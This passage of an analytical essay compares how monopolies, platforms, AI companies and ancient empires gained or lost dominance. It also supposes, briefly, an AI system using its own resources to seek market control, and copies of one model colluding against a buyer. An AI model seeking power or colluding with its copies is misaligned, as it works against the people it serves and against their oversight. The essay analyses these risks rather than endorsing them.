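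The chief objection is that Standard's large discounts may have reflected lower costs. Standard filled whole trains and built its own tank cars, which it leased to the railways. The Cato Institute's *Reappraising Standard Oil*, a free-market account, argues that rebates shared the resulting savings and were common in many trades. One refiner in McGee's record agreed that "everybody got drawbacks in those days". Savings could explain why Standard paid less, but not the South Improvement Company, an 1872 scheme in which the railways would also have given Standard and its partners part of what their rivals paid to ship oil. Protests by oil producers stopped the scheme before it took effect, so it is evidence of what the railways were willing to do, not of how Standard grew.

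Klein (2012), in *The “Hub-and-Spoke” Conspiracy that Created the Standard Oil Monopoly*, writes that scholars now almost universally accept preferential rail rates as crucial to Standard's rise. Klein helped develop this theory and is hardly a neutral judge, but Priest (2012), in *Rethinking the Economic Basis of the Standard Oil Refining Monopoly*, also calls it the dominant explanation, despite setting out to rethink it. Priest also warns that nobody understands Standard's success well.

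McGee's account of Standard Oil and Granitz and Klein's railway theory are more compatible than they seem. McGee explains how Standard took over its rivals, and the railway theory explains why many owners would accept an ordinary price for a business that had recently been promising. Standard did not own the railways, but it did own the pipelines that then replaced them as the bottleneck.

### How Standard lost share before 1911

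Estimates of Standard's share differ according to who made them. John Archbold, one of its executives, testified that the share had probably fallen to 75% by 1888. The Foundation for Economic Education, a free-market group, gives 90% for 1899 and treats that year as the peak. Frank Kellogg, the government's lawyer, told the Supreme Court that Standard still controlled at least 85% of the business (*Oral Argument of Frank B. Kellogg, on Behalf of the United States*). The Cato Institute puts its share of refining below 70% by 1911. Prosecutors had a reason to choose high figures and Standard's defenders low ones, but historians generally agree that the share fell substantially in the company's last decade.

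New oil fields caused much of Standard's decline. Standard had built its system around Pennsylvania and Ohio, but in 1901 drillers struck a huge field at Spindletop, near the Texas coast, and others opened in Oklahoma and California. Gulf Oil and Texaco grew by using Texan crude, which they could pipe a short distance to the sea without Standard's network. Standard's share of American crude production fell from 33% in 1898 to 11% in 1906. *The Failure of Structural Remedies in Sherman Act Monopolization Cases* (Crandall, 2001) concludes that Standard's position was eroding before the court acted and that the break-up had no visible effect on output or prices. Crandall had advised Microsoft in its monopoly case, but the growth of Gulf and Texaco before 1911 is not in dispute.

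Demand was also moving away from kerosene, the product Standard dominated. In Cleveland, by a Standard manager's count, kerosene pedlars fell from 115 in 1902 to 40 in 1908, while natural-gas meters went from none to about 84,000, though a former employee blamed Standard's own delivery wagons for the pedlars' decline. Gasoline, once almost a waste product, outsold kerosene by 1910. Texan crude was poor for making kerosene but good as fuel for ships and locomotives, so the new companies could grow without first taking Standard's customers.

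Standard kept growing through these years, but its share fell because the rest of the industry grew faster, in places and products where its old advantages mattered little.

### US Steel and the Bell System

US Steel lost its dominance without being broken up. The banker J. P. Morgan created it in 1901 by merging Andrew Carnegie's steel company with several large competitors, and it began with about two-thirds of American steel production. The government sued to dissolve it and lost in 1920. *The Problem of Bigness* (Lamoreaux, 2019) describes how early antitrust enforcement focused on how large firms treated their rivals, so as not to punish firms that had grown by innovating. US Steel treated its rivals gently, and its chairman, Elbert Gary, invited them to dinners to discuss keeping prices steady. Steady high prices suited smaller producers such as Bethlehem Steel, which used the profits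 to expand. By the mid-1930s US Steel's share had fallen to about a third.

The Bell System lost its first monopoly when Alexander Graham Bell's two basic telephone patents expired in 1893 and 1894. Thousands of independent companies and cooperatives began stringing wires, often in small towns that Bell had ignored, and by 1907 they had nearly half the country's telephones. Bell built a second monopoly by cutting its rates, buying competitors and refusing to connect others to its long-distance lines, which an independent company could not easily duplicate.

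In July 1913 the government sued Bell's parent company, AT&T. In the settlement that December, AT&T agreed to connect independents to its long-distance network, sell its stake in the telegraph company Western Union and stop buying direct competitors without permission. In 1921 Congress made such purchases legal with regulators' approval. By then AT&T presented itself as a public service that should have a monopoly and accept regulated prices in return. By the middle of the century it was dominant again, and regulators largely kept competitors out of its long-distance business until 1969. In the 1970s they still tried to stop one competitor, MCI, from offering ordinary long-distance calls. As with the East India Company, the legal limits that the government imposed to restrain Bell also made its position safer, until Bell was broken up in 1984.

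### Giving up share for profit

US Steel's decline may have been good business, even though it looks like a failure. A high price earns more now but encourages competitors to enter. Keeping them out requires a lower price, which reduces current profit. According to the theory of dynamic limit pricing, owners who weigh this tradeoff over time may do best by letting the company's market share shrink slowly.

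Suppose customers buy 100 million barrels of oil a year whatever the price, and one company supplies 90% of them. If it sets its price to make $2 of profit per barrel, no newcomer can make money, and it keeps its share. If it sets its price to make $5 per barrel, newcomers enter and it loses a tenth of its remaining share each year. Its owners discount future money at 10% a year, so $110 next year is worth $100 to them now. The last row of the table shows a market that is harder to enter, where the company loses only a twentieth each year.

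| Policy | Profit in the first year | Share after ten years | Value today of all future profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low price, no entry | $180 million | 90% | $1.8 billion |
| High price, easy entry | $450 million | 31% | $2.25 billion |
| High price, difficult entry | $450 million | 54% | $3 billion |

From the tenth year onward, if rivals can enter easily, the company earns less each year at the high price than it would at the low one. The high price is still better for these owners, because the large early profits outweigh the profits they give up later. Barriers to entry make the company more profitable and slow its decline.

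Caves, Fortunato and Ghemawat (1984), in *The Decline of Dominant Firms, 1905–1929*, reached the same conclusion about barriers by simulating a fuller model. They then tested whether the model could explain how much market share 42 once-dominant American manufacturers lost and how much profit they earned. The results agreed substantially with the theory. The companies behaved much as if their managers had been deliberately trading market share for wealth.

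Falling shares alone would be weak evidence for this. Many firms selected because they were once dominant will lose ground afterwards whatever their managers decide. Sutton (2004) explains in *Market Share Dynamics and the ‘Persistence of Leadership’ Debate* that a leader may also stay ahead of an equally capable rival for decades even if their market shares change at random, so slow decline does not have to be a strategy. The study of 42 firms is more persuasive because its model had to account for profits as well as shares, though managers who never thought about the trade-off could have produced a similar pattern.

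An actor that wanted control rather than profit would probably keep its prices low to hold its market share. In the example with easy entry, keeping 90% of the market costs the owners $450 million, a fifth of what the company would otherwise be worth, and someone who valued the position itself might accept that loss. Patient owners would lose nothing, because at a discount rate below about 6.7% the low price is also the more profitable one. A listed AI company would have to justify low prices to its shareholders, but a government would not, and neither would an AI system pursuing its own goals with its own resources. Outsiders might not notice that such an actor wanted control, since young companies often spend investors' money to gain customers. The record of profit-seeking monopolies may therefore make dominance look more temporary than it would be for an actor that wanted to keep it. But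 a low price keeps out only competitors with higher costs, and much of Standard's decline was not a choice, since cheaper kerosene would not have stopped drillers from finding oil in Texas or motorists from buying gasoline.

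## How platform firms hold their users

Standard Oil owned the pipelines that other refiners needed, and the English East India Company had an army. Google has no comparable power to force people to use its search engine. Anyone can switch to another in seconds for free, yet about nine in ten web searches still go through Google. Microsoft's Windows had a similar share of personal computers in the 1990s and still runs on most of those in use today.

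Platform firms keep their users mainly through network effects, default settings, learning from user data, and control of a layer that other businesses build on. These forces often work together, but some are much stronger than others.

### The four forces

A network effect is a product's gain in value to each user as more people use it. The Bell System had one, because a telephone is worth more when there are more people to call. Windows had a less direct one. People bought Windows computers because the programs they wanted ran on them, and programmers wrote for Windows because it had the most buyers. IBM tried to compete in 1994 with its own operating system, OS/2 Warp. It spent tens of millions of dollars trying to attract programmers and ended up with about 2,500 programs, while Windows had over 70,000, according to the judge in the US government's case against Microsoft. *Monopoly Power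 on the Web*, a 2001 study of search engines, borrows the term "collective switching cost" for this kind of problem. Moving ten people to a new network is more than ten times as hard as moving one, because each wants to know that the others will come too.

A default is what users get if they do nothing. Google spends about $26 billion a year to be the default search engine on browsers and Android devices, a figure from court records that Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026) cite in *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*. Apple alone gets an estimated $20 billion a year, according to Silverio (2026), in *How Is AI Really Impacting Google?*

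Search engines also improve with use. If most people who type a certain phrase skip the first result and click the third, the engine can move the third one up. More users mean more such corrections, which may attract more users. Omidyar Network's case against Google (2020) also listed the data that Google collects through Android and an index of 500 to 600 billion web pages. The index is a different kind of barrier, because a rival with enough money could build one without any users.

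A company controls a layer when other businesses have to go through its product to reach their customers. Many people start on Google even when they want a specialised site, such as one for travel or shopping. *Market or Markets?* (2024) found that Google's share in many such fields was much larger when measured by whole search sessions instead of single searches. Google's ranking can therefore determine which of these businesses get visitors. *An engine not a camera* (2024) calls this "performative power", meaning how much a platform can change its users' behaviour by changing its algorithm, and measures it by rearranging Google's results and tracking clicks. Microsoft used its control of Windows more directly, by building in its own browser, Internet Explorer. By 2001 Internet Explorer had about 75% of the browser market.

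Internet Explorer's start page led people to MSN, Microsoft's own website, and *Monopoly Power on the Web* reports that more than 60% of users never changed their start page. Microsoft probably had the best default on the internet. The four largest search companies then had 58% of the market between them, and Google went on to overtake them all, so a default can evidently lose to a better product. But Google now has both the defaults and the reputation, which makes it hard to tell how much each helps it keep its users.

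### Paying people to leave Google

Allcott and colleagues ran an experiment to separate the two, and released a first version of their study in January 2025. In March and April 2024 they recruited American desktop users from Prolific, an online survey panel, and asked them to install a browser extension that recorded their searches. The final sample was 1,461 people, 96% of whom mainly used Google. The only alternative in the study was Microsoft's Bing.

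The researchers randomly assigned the Google users to groups. When they required some users to choose a default search engine and showed them how to change it, only 1.2% chose Bing. They offered others money to use Bing for two weeks, and 58% of those offered $10 switched. A $1 offer was enough to raise Bing's share of searches to 31%, but a $25 offer raised it only to 74%. This suggests that many people have little preference between search engines, though a sizeable minority has a strong one.

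After the two weeks, the researchers asked the paid group to choose again, this time without payment. Of those who had switched for $10, 33% stayed with Bing. In a survey of people who stayed, 66% said Bing was better than they had expected.

Another group was offered $10 to switch to Bing for two days, and nobody reminded them to switch back. Two months later, those who had accepted still made 46% of their searches on Bing. When the researchers asked people in this group why they were still using Bing, 42% said they had forgotten to change back or that it was too much effort, and 38% said they preferred it.

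The table shows Bing's share of searches for each whole group of Google users, including those who turned the money down.

| Treatment | Bing's share during the paid period | Bing's share at the end |
|---|---|---|
| None (control group) | No payment | About 1% |
| Required to choose a default | No payment | 2.5% |
| Offered money to use Bing for two weeks, then required to choose | 60% | 22% |
| Offered $10 to use Bing for two days, then left alone | 73% | About 40% |

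The people in the second and third rows had the same free choice, so the difference between 2.5% and 22% comes from having used Bing. Most of the further rise to 40% is probably due to inertia, since nobody made the last group choose.

The researchers built a model of the market from these results. Among people whose browser starts with Google, a rival's share is (1 − φ) × p, where φ is the fraction who never reconsider their default and p is the fraction of the rest who would pick the rival, given their beliefs about its quality and the trouble of switching. The trouble of switching was negligible, but φ was 34%, so a search engine that all of these people preferred would get only about two-thirds of them.

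The model predicts that Bing's share of the American desktop search market would rise from 11% to 24% if people paid attention, could switch freely and knew how good Bing was. Google would still have about three-quarters. A screen asking new Chrome users to choose would add only 1.3 percentage points to Bing's share, because people would choose before they had tried Bing. Making Bing the default everywhere would add 39 points but leave the average user worse off by the equivalent of $73 a year. The best compromise would be to start everyone on Bing and ask them to choose later, which would cut Google's share by 15 points while leaving users almost no worse off.

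So most people do prefer Google, and its defaults work mainly by keeping them from finding out whether they would like something else. Whether they prefer it for its quality is less clear. When the researchers secretly reversed the order of Bing's results for some of the paid users, Bing's ratings fell, but its share dropped by only 3.4 points. That drop could be due to chance, though the data also fit a drop of up to 9 points. The Google users had expected Bing's results to be nearly as bad as the reversed ones.

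User data mattered less than is usually claimed. In Bing's search logs, the share of searches that led to a click rose with the logarithm of the number of past queries, so each doubling of the data added the same small amount. With all of Google's data, Bing's click rate would rise from 23.5% to 24.8%. This estimate depends on strong assumptions, and the researchers call it more speculative than their other results.

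The study leaves out phones, where changing a default may be harder. Its participants take surveys for money, so they may be unusually willing to switch for $10. Three of the five economists used to work at Microsoft Research and another has consulted for Google, so their possible biases don't all favor the same company.

### How the phone bypassed Windows

Microsoft kept its hold on the desktop, but people began doing more of their computing on phones after Apple released the iPhone in 2007 and the first Android phone followed in 2008. Windows programs were written for a keyboard, a mouse and an Intel-compatible chip, so Microsoft's huge library of software was useless on a phone. When Microsoft launched a modern phone system in 2010, the iPhone already had hundreds of thousands of apps. Windows phones had few buyers, so few developers wrote apps for them, and the shortage of apps kept buyers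 away. IBM had faced the same problem with OS/2. Microsoft bought Nokia's phone business in 2014 and wrote off $7.6 billion on it the next year. By 2017 more internet use worldwide came from Android than from Windows.

Google managed the same change much better. It had bought Android in 2005, gave it free to phone makers, and made sure Google search came with it. It also paid Apple to make Google the default search engine on the iPhone. A network effect keeps people on one kind of device, but a new kind of device can start a new network. Defaults can be easier to carry over to the new device, provided the company can pay for them or owns the device's software.

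This resembles Standard Oil's decline, in which the market grew fastest where the company's old advantages didn't apply. Microsoft stayed very profitable and later built a large cloud business, so a company can lose its dominance of computing without becoming weak.

### Google and the AI assistants

AI assistants could bypass Google in a similar way, since they answer many questions that people used to type into a search box. Google still had record revenue and about 90% of the search market in June 2026, according to *Google dominance is cracking in the AI era* (Stan, 2026). But market share, the usual measure, compares Google only with other search engines, so it doesn't count the questions people now take to AI assistants.

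*Google's Search Volume Is About 5x ChatGPT's, OpenAI Says* (Southern, 2026) reports OpenAI's estimate that ChatGPT gets about a fifth as many search-like questions as Google, counting each question that leads ChatGPT to search the web. Adding these to conventional searches would cut Google's share from 90% to roughly 76%. OpenAI has an interest in a high count, and other traffic data differ from its estimate. The calculation also leaves out other assistants, including Google's own.

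People seem to be adding assistants more than abandoning Google. According to the traffic-measurement firm Similarweb, 95% of ChatGPT users still use Google (Southern, *People Aren't Leaving Google For AI. They're Using Both*, 2026). But they may be searching less often. A research paper links wider access to ChatGPT's search feature to a 9% drop in traditional search (covered in Southern, *ChatGPT Access Tied To 9% Drop In Traditional Search*, 2026). Silverio concludes that AI has expanded the search market but reduced Google's share of it. Google's search revenue still grew in the third quarter of 2026, but its growth slowed for the second quarter in a row, and the shares of its parent company, Alphabet, fell 13%.

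Google is responding much as it did to the phone. In May it put an AI-powered search box in front of its existing users, which EMARKETER's *Google seeks to reinvent search as AI competition intensifies with OpenAI* (2026) describes as its biggest redesign of search in 25 years. Its Gemini assistant is also gaining, and ChatGPT's share of the assistant market fell below 50% for the first time in June (Hale, *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time*, 2026). So far the evidence suggests a modest loss of search share, part of which Google may win back through Gemini. It is still early to judge, because ChatGPT is four years old, and Windows also still looked dominant four years after the iPhone came out.

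### The AI model market in late 2026

David Sacks, the All-In co-host, says that Anthropic is on course to become the most powerful monopoly in history. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had earlier told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, "I don't think this field's going to be a monopoly," adding that his lawyers never want him to use the word. He expected "three, maybe four" providers. Both men have motives for saying this, since Sacks regularly criticizes Anthropic and a chief executive is unlikely to predict that his own company will become a monopoly.

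Growth is the best evidence for Sacks's view. In *An update on AI's most important number*, You and Bye (2026) write that Anthropic and OpenAI are growing at least as fast as any company of their size ever has. But Anthropic has both gained and lost ground against OpenAI within a year. The table compares their annualized revenue. The first two rows come from You and Bye, with OpenAI's 2025 figure calculated from the two companies' combined total. The last row comes from *AI* by Parekh (2026), who describes OpenAI as heading towards the figure shown.

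| Date | Anthropic | OpenAI | Anthropic's share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | $9 billion | About $21 billion | 30% |
| August 2026 | $65 billion | About $40 billion | 62% |
| November 2026 | $81 billion | About $70 billion | 54% |

Google is missing because its AI income is mixed in with search, cloud computing and subscriptions.

Anthropic's quarterly revenue rose 144% in the second quarter and 47% in the third, according to Sacra, which researches technology companies. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) attributes the slowdown to a temporary decline in the quality of Anthropic's models relative to its rivals', and expects growth to pick up again. If Anthropic's customers were captive, its growth would not have slowed so quickly after a few disappointing releases.

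Customers find it easy to switch between AI providers. Sacra reports that companies often use both Anthropic and OpenAI and move work between them as new models come out. On OpenRouter, a service that lets developers use many companies' models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna ranked third by volume in one August week, after OpenAI cut prices, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 ranked ninth. Volume there is not the same as spending. Anthropic's five largest customers supply about a quarter of its revenue, so losing a few of them would hurt the company.

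Investors see more loyalty among Anthropic's existing customers, who were spending about nine times as much as a year earlier. PitchBook (2026) considers this kind of business revenue safer than consumer revenue because it rests on contracts rather than habit. But a customer can increase its spending with Anthropic and OpenAI at the same time. Harrison Rolfes, an analyst interviewed in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, treats deep integration into customers' work as something Anthropic still has to achieve. If AI agents come to hold years of a company's procedures and records, switching providers could become much harder.

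Prices also look competitive. According to Parekh's comparison, Anthropic and OpenAI charge the same list price for their top models. Anthropic estimated that its price cuts reduced revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, about 3.5% of third-quarter revenue. In *AI spend is being pulled in two different directions*, Kharazian (2026) finds that cheaper models are pushing down what American businesses spend on AI.

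Google holds most of the defaults in this market and can build Gemini into Search, Android and Chrome. Anthropic has to win defaults one employer at a time, such as the consulting firm Deloitte, which has made Claude available to more than 470,000 employees. User data has not given OpenAI a decisive lead. ChatGPT had over a billion weekly users in August, far more than Claude, yet Anthropic passed OpenAI in revenue and the two companies' best public models are level on one widely used index.

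Companies build products on AI models, as they did on Windows, but a model's owner has less control over those companies than Microsoft had. When Anthropic launched a legal product that competed with Spellbook, a contract-review company that used Anthropic's models, Spellbook moved much of its spending to OpenAI. Makers of Windows programs could not switch in this way when Microsoft entered their markets, because most of their customers had Windows. The coding company Cursor has gone further and built its own model on top of a Chinese open-weight one.

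AI companies also depend on suppliers of chips and data centres. Anthropic runs its models on chips from Amazon, Google and Nvidia, partly to avoid relying on a single supplier. It pays $1.25 billion a month for SpaceX's data centres under a deal that either side can leave with 90 days' notice, according to InterCapital. Anthropic has also committed at least $121.3 billion to hosting by Google, which is its investor, supplier and competitor. If chips become scarce, Google could decide how much of its capacity to keep for Gemini.

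Capital is the highest barrier to new competitors. Anthropic has $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). That is about eleven years of revenue at its October rate. About $70.7 billion falls due within a year, and under some contracts Anthropic must pay even for capacity it doesn't use. OpenAI's commitments are around $750 billion. These sums keep out most newcomers but not Google, which planned to raise $80 billion for its own build-out. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) cited Google's plan as a reason Anthropic's lead could be fleeting. The commitments could also ruin a leader that overestimated demand.

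### Why three or four firms

Amodei's forecast rests on the high cost of entry. He told Patel that network effects gave Facebook its monopoly, while high entry costs produce a handful of firms, as in cloud computing. A new entrant with $100 billion would also have to match the skills of existing companies, and its entry would lower everyone's profits.

He compared the result to a Cournot equilibrium, in which a few firms each decide how much to produce and the price settles above cost. In the simplest textbook version, with n identical firms and a straight-line demand curve, the price lies 1/(n + 1) of the way from cost to the most that any customer would pay. That is halfway for a monopolist, a quarter of the way for three firms and a fifth for four. Profits fall as the number of competitors rises, but three or four firms still make some profit.

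Patel objected that the three leading companies were losing money. Amodei answered with a hypothetical model that costs $1 billion to train and $1 billion to run, and earns $4 billion. The model makes a $2 billion profit, but the company loses money because it is already spending $10 billion on the next one. Patel thought the profit would last only as long as the model stayed ahead, and that knowledge of how to build AI spreads unusually fast. Anthropic's results now fit Amodei's picture of modest profits fairly well. Its third-quarter operating margin was 15% excluding stock-based pay and charitable donations, and slightly negative including them.

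The evidence from 2026 favours Amodei over Sacks, since the leader keeps losing ground to rivals and its customers can leave. But a market with three or four providers can still concentrate a great deal of power, and Amodei has said he is uncomfortable with how suddenly this concentration happened (Angelo, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei expresses deep discomfort*). Competition between a few companies protects their customers from high prices, but it does less for people whose jobs or governments come to depend on all of them.

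### Copies that cooperate

Amodei's forecast also assumes that AI has no strong network effect, but one could still appear. A commenter on *On the Baker-Anthropic Conversation, Power Acquisition and Escape Velocity* argues that copies of one developer's AI can probably coordinate much better than people or AI systems from different developers can. Large organisations have usually become harder to run as they grew, because their members misunderstand, distrust or work against one another. Copies of the same system might avoid many of these problems. Another reader adds that this advantage would hold whether the AI systems obey their users or share good values. Obedient systems could delegate work to their own copies, and systems with shared values could trust one another.

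The essay's author had argued that AI agents make coordination easier because they communicate so fast. Fast communication would help every developer's agents, including mixed groups of them, but better cooperation between copies of the same model would favour the developer with the most copies. If a company's suppliers and customers all used Claude, the company would gain by using Claude too, and it might not switch to a slightly better or cheaper rival. The author accepted this as a good argument.

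The advantage is strongest inside a single organisation, where all the agents serve the same owner. It is weaker between organisations, because a buyer's agent and a seller's agent have opposing instructions even if they are copies of the same model. A buyer might prefer a different developer's model in case two copies cooperated against it. Common technical standards can also reduce the advantage. For example, Anthropic's Model Context Protocol gives AI systems a standard way to connect to other companies' tools and data.

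Companies now mix Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, which suggests that any such effect is still small. An early sign would be businesses choosing a model because their trading partners use it, even when another is better or cheaper.

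## How empires absorbed their rivals

A city that Rome had conquered could leave only by fighting, whereas Anthropic's customers can move to OpenAI. Conquest also strengthens the winner as it weakens the loser, because the winner takes the loser's soldiers and taxes. Rome and Qin used these gains to absorb nearly every strong rival within reach. Both rose slowly, so their rivals had plenty of time to respond.

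### When one conquest pays for the next

A conqueror has to spend part of what it wins on the garrisons and officials needed to keep it, and sometimes on putting down revolts. Only what remains can go towards the next war. The English East India Company had such a surplus from Bengal's taxes, at least after its first difficult years.

Suppose a state has a field army of 40,000 and conquers its neighbours one at a time. Each neighbour can support 20,000 soldiers. The nearest needs a garrison of 8,000, and each one after that needs 4,000 more than the last, because orders and supplies have further to travel. For simplicity, the wars cause no losses.

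| Conquest | Soldiers gained | Garrison needed | Left for the next war | Field army afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 20,000 | 8,000 | 12,000 | 52,000 |
| Second | 20,000 | 12,000 | 8,000 | 60,000 |
| Third | 20,000 | 16,000 | 4,000 | 64,000 |
| Fourth | 20,000 | 20,000 | 0 | 64,000 |
| Fifth | 20,000 | 24,000 | −4,000 | 60,000 |

This state should stop after three conquests. If better roads or officials cut the extra garrison needed at each step from 4,000 to 2,000, six conquests would be worthwhile and the field army would reach 82,000.

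Scholars of international relations call this weakening with distance the loss-of-strength gradient. One of them, Robert Gilpin, argued that every expanding state eventually faces rising costs and falling returns. In *Toward a Dynamic Theory of International Politics*, the political scientist Victoria Hui (2004) accepts this but points out that governments can change both. Qin mainly increased what it could extract from its land and people, while Rome mainly kept down the cost of holding what it had won.

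### Rome's allies

In 340 BC the Latin cities went to war against Rome, their neighbour and former ally. Rome had beaten them by 338. It dissolved their league and dealt with each city separately, giving some of them full Roman citizenship, others citizenship without a vote, and the rest treaties of alliance. Over the next seventy years it imposed similar treaties on most of the Italian peninsula.

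An allied city governed itself and paid Rome no tax. It had to follow Rome's foreign policy and send soldiers when Rome asked, covering all their expenses except food. In return, its men got a share of the plunder and sometimes of the confiscated land. Rome therefore needed very few officials in Italy, and settlers who farmed their own land in colonies did much of the garrisoning. But because the allies supplied soldiers and no money, they were useful to Rome only in wartime, which gave it a reason to fight somewhere almost every year.

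The Greek historian Polybius recorded that Rome could call on more than 700,000 infantry and 70,000 cavalry in 225 BC, over half of them from its allies. Historians dispute the details, but the scale explains how Rome survived the next war. Hannibal of Carthage came down from the Alps in 218 with about 26,000 men and destroyed several Roman armies. At Cannae in 216, his army killed perhaps 50,000 soldiers in a day. Much of southern Italy then joined him, but the Latins and most of central Italy did not, and four years later Rome had about 25 legions under arms. Carthage made peace in 201.

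Rome's next opponents were the Greek kingdoms of the eastern Mediterranean. Two smaller states, Rhodes and Pergamon, felt threatened by Philip V of Macedon and asked Rome for help. Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth (2007), in *The Balance of Power in World History*, describe a trap that such states can fall into. Siding with a strong but distant power against a weaker one nearby may be reasonable, but it can remove the strong power's most serious rival. Rome defeated Philip in 197 BC and the other great eastern king, Antiochus III, about seven years later. In 168 it abolished the Macedonian monarchy. Conquest now supplied money as well as soldiers for further wars, and Rome brought home so much treasure from Macedon that its citizens in Italy stopped paying direct tax in 167.

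Some historians attribute Rome's success to an unusually warlike society. According to reading notes by the blogger ahorbinski, Arthur Eckstein agrees that Rome was "highly militarized" but argues that a state's character cannot explain its rise without considering the system of states around it. Rome's neighbours were also fighting constantly. If they were about as warlike as Rome, the better explanation is that Rome gained more soldiers from each victory. The Italian allies revolted in 91 BC, nearly 250 years after the Latin settlement. On the usual view, they mainly wanted Roman citizenship, and Rome ended most of the fighting by granting it.

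### Qin and its divided rivals

China had no dominant state when Qin began to rise. Hui (2005) compares the country between 656 and 221 BC with early modern Europe because both contained independent territorial states that fought, traded and formed alliances. For the first three centuries, alliances, stronger neighbours or overexpansion stopped every state that tried to dominate the others. Qin, on the western edge, was seldom one of the contenders. Between 419 and 385 BC it lost considerable territory to its neighbour Wei.

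The reforms that Shang Yang began in 356 BC borrowed heavily from Wei and other states, but Qin applied them more thoroughly. It replaced nobles with a hierarchy of appointed officials that ran from prefectures down to villages, and it registered individual households. It gave land to every registered man, taxed almost everything he produced above subsistence, and conscripted him. Victorious soldiers received land, honours and servants, while deserters faced torture or death. By one estimate, Qin took nearly two-thirds of a household's output in taxes, though Hui knows of no systematic study of the whole burden.

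Qin's behaviour changed along with its capacity. Hui counts the wars that involved at least one great power:

| | 656–357 BC | 356–221 BC |
|---|---|---|
| Wars involving great powers | 161 | 95 |
| Wars that Qin started | 11 (7%) | 51 (54%) |

Qin won 47 of the 51 wars it started in the later period. It dealt with distance by taking nearby land first and using each gain as a base for the next attack.

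Qin's neighbours knew that they could unite against the strongest state, a policy diplomats called *hezong*. Yet Qin's 51 wars provoked only eight allied responses, and Qin defeated or broke up five of those alliances. The other states were too busy attacking one another. The six that Qin eventually conquered fought among themselves in 27 of the 95 wars. For decades, Qi, in the east, also looked at least as dangerous as Qin, until an alliance crushed Qi in 284 BC. By the time Qin was plainly the main threat, it had already destroyed the best troops of Han and Wei.

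Qin also worked to keep its rivals apart. In 312 BC it offered the king of Chu 600 *li* of territory (a *li* is about half a kilometre) to abandon his alliance with Qi. He agreed, but Qin handed over only six. During a long war with Zhao, Qin bribed officials there to get a capable general dismissed, and in 260 BC it won a crushing victory over Zhao's army. In 247 an allied army under a general from Wei drove Qin's forces back to the Yellow River. Qin's agents then spread a rumour that the general wanted the throne, his king dismissed him, and the alliance collapsed. Many such stories survive in texts compiled under the Han dynasty, which replaced Qin and had reason to make it look treacherous, so the details are somewhat doubtful, though the defeats are well established.

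By 257 BC Qin held about half the territory of the competing states, and Hui thinks the other six together could no longer match it. The allied victory over Qin in 247 suggests that its hegemony began slightly later. In 236 Qin's strategist Li Si argued that a slow advance would now give the others time to recover and combine, and Qin switched to rapid conquest. It took Han in 230, Zhao in 228, Wei in 225, Chu in 223, Yan in 222 and Qi in 221. Qin divided each conquered state into prefectures and counties run by its own officials.

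### Why Europe turned out differently

Rivals in early modern Europe combined against would-be conquerors more successfully than Chinese states had. Hui attributes this partly to how European rulers paid for war. Kings of France and Spain hired mercenaries, borrowed from financiers and sold public offices. These methods raised armies quickly but used up future revenue, and soldiers mutinied when their pay was late. Few rulers could win decisively or hold what they won, so most wars changed little, and their neighbours survived to join the next coalition. In a later review, Hui traces the difference to whether trade expanded before or after the states began to compete, since trade supplied the financiers and mercenaries. Chinese rulers had instead begun by building up their own administrations.

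Revolutionary France finally adopted conscription, national taxes and promotion by merit, and under Napoleon it nearly dominated Europe. Napoleon invaded Russia in 1812 with about 600,000 men, half of them supplied by his allies. By comparison, Qin reportedly sent the same number against Chu using only its own people, although all the Chinese states together had about 20 million inhabitants and France alone had about 25 million. Napoleon's allies could change sides, and Britain offered them money to do so. He could not destroy defeated armies as Qin did, because he needed them for his next campaign.

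France's reforms were revolutionary and alarmed everyone. Qin only did more thoroughly what its neighbours were already doing, and for decades it claimed to be recovering its old place among the great powers, which was fairly credible because it had recently lost so much land. A slow rise can therefore weaken balancing (allying or arming against the strongest actor). Rivals have more time to act, but for much of it they may see no reason to.

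Hui rejects several simpler explanations, noting that mountains and great rivers divided China too and that Europe's states also shared a culture. Her answer on culture is less convincing, because she also argues that Qin could absorb its neighbours easily when they already had similar officials and local governments. Her theory also explains outcomes better than it predicts them. With only two systems to compare and many differences between them, it is hard to tell which difference mattered most, and she warns that nobody could have known either result in advance.

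### Eight cases and no general tendency

Many international relations scholars assumed that Europe's balance of power was the norm. In the best-known version of this theory, Kenneth Waltz argued that states that want to survive will act to stop any one state from dominating. In *Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History* (2007), Wohlforth, Little and colleagues tested this claim on eight case studies covering more than 2,000 years, none from modern Europe. The companion volume by Kaufman and colleagues contains the full studies.

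| Case study | Period | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Assyria and the Middle East | 900–600 BC | Assyria dominated most of the region, then collapsed |
| Greek city-states and Persia | 5th century BC | Persia failed to conquer mainland Greece |
| The Greek states and Rome | About 201–200 BC | Greek states brought in Rome, which came to dominate them |
| India | About 600–232 BC | The Maurya empire came to rule most of the subcontinent |
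| China | 656–221 BC | Qin conquered its rivals |
| Rome's constitution and empire | Roman republic and empire | Rome dominated the Mediterranean |
| The Americas | AD 1400–1800 | The Aztec and Inca empires dominated their regions until Spain conquered them |
| East Asia | AD 1300–1900 | China was the senior power for most of the period |

The researchers counted a system as balanced if it had two or more great powers of comparable strength. They counted it as mainly hierarchical if one state dominated most of it politically and militarily, even if some neighbours remained independent. They defined hegemony as effective control over another state's foreign policy, a looser standard than being too strong for any coalition to constrain. They also asked whether states had at least tried to balance, and counted an alliance only if it was meant to stop a potential hegemon of the whole system rather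 than a troublesome neighbour.

Kaufman and colleagues report that their cases ended in hegemony "over and over again", but two of the eight studies concern Rome, so they are not eight independent results. The researchers also checked a dataset covering most of the recorded history of international systems and found that balanced and unbalanced periods were about equally common. They concluded that international systems have no general tendency towards balance.

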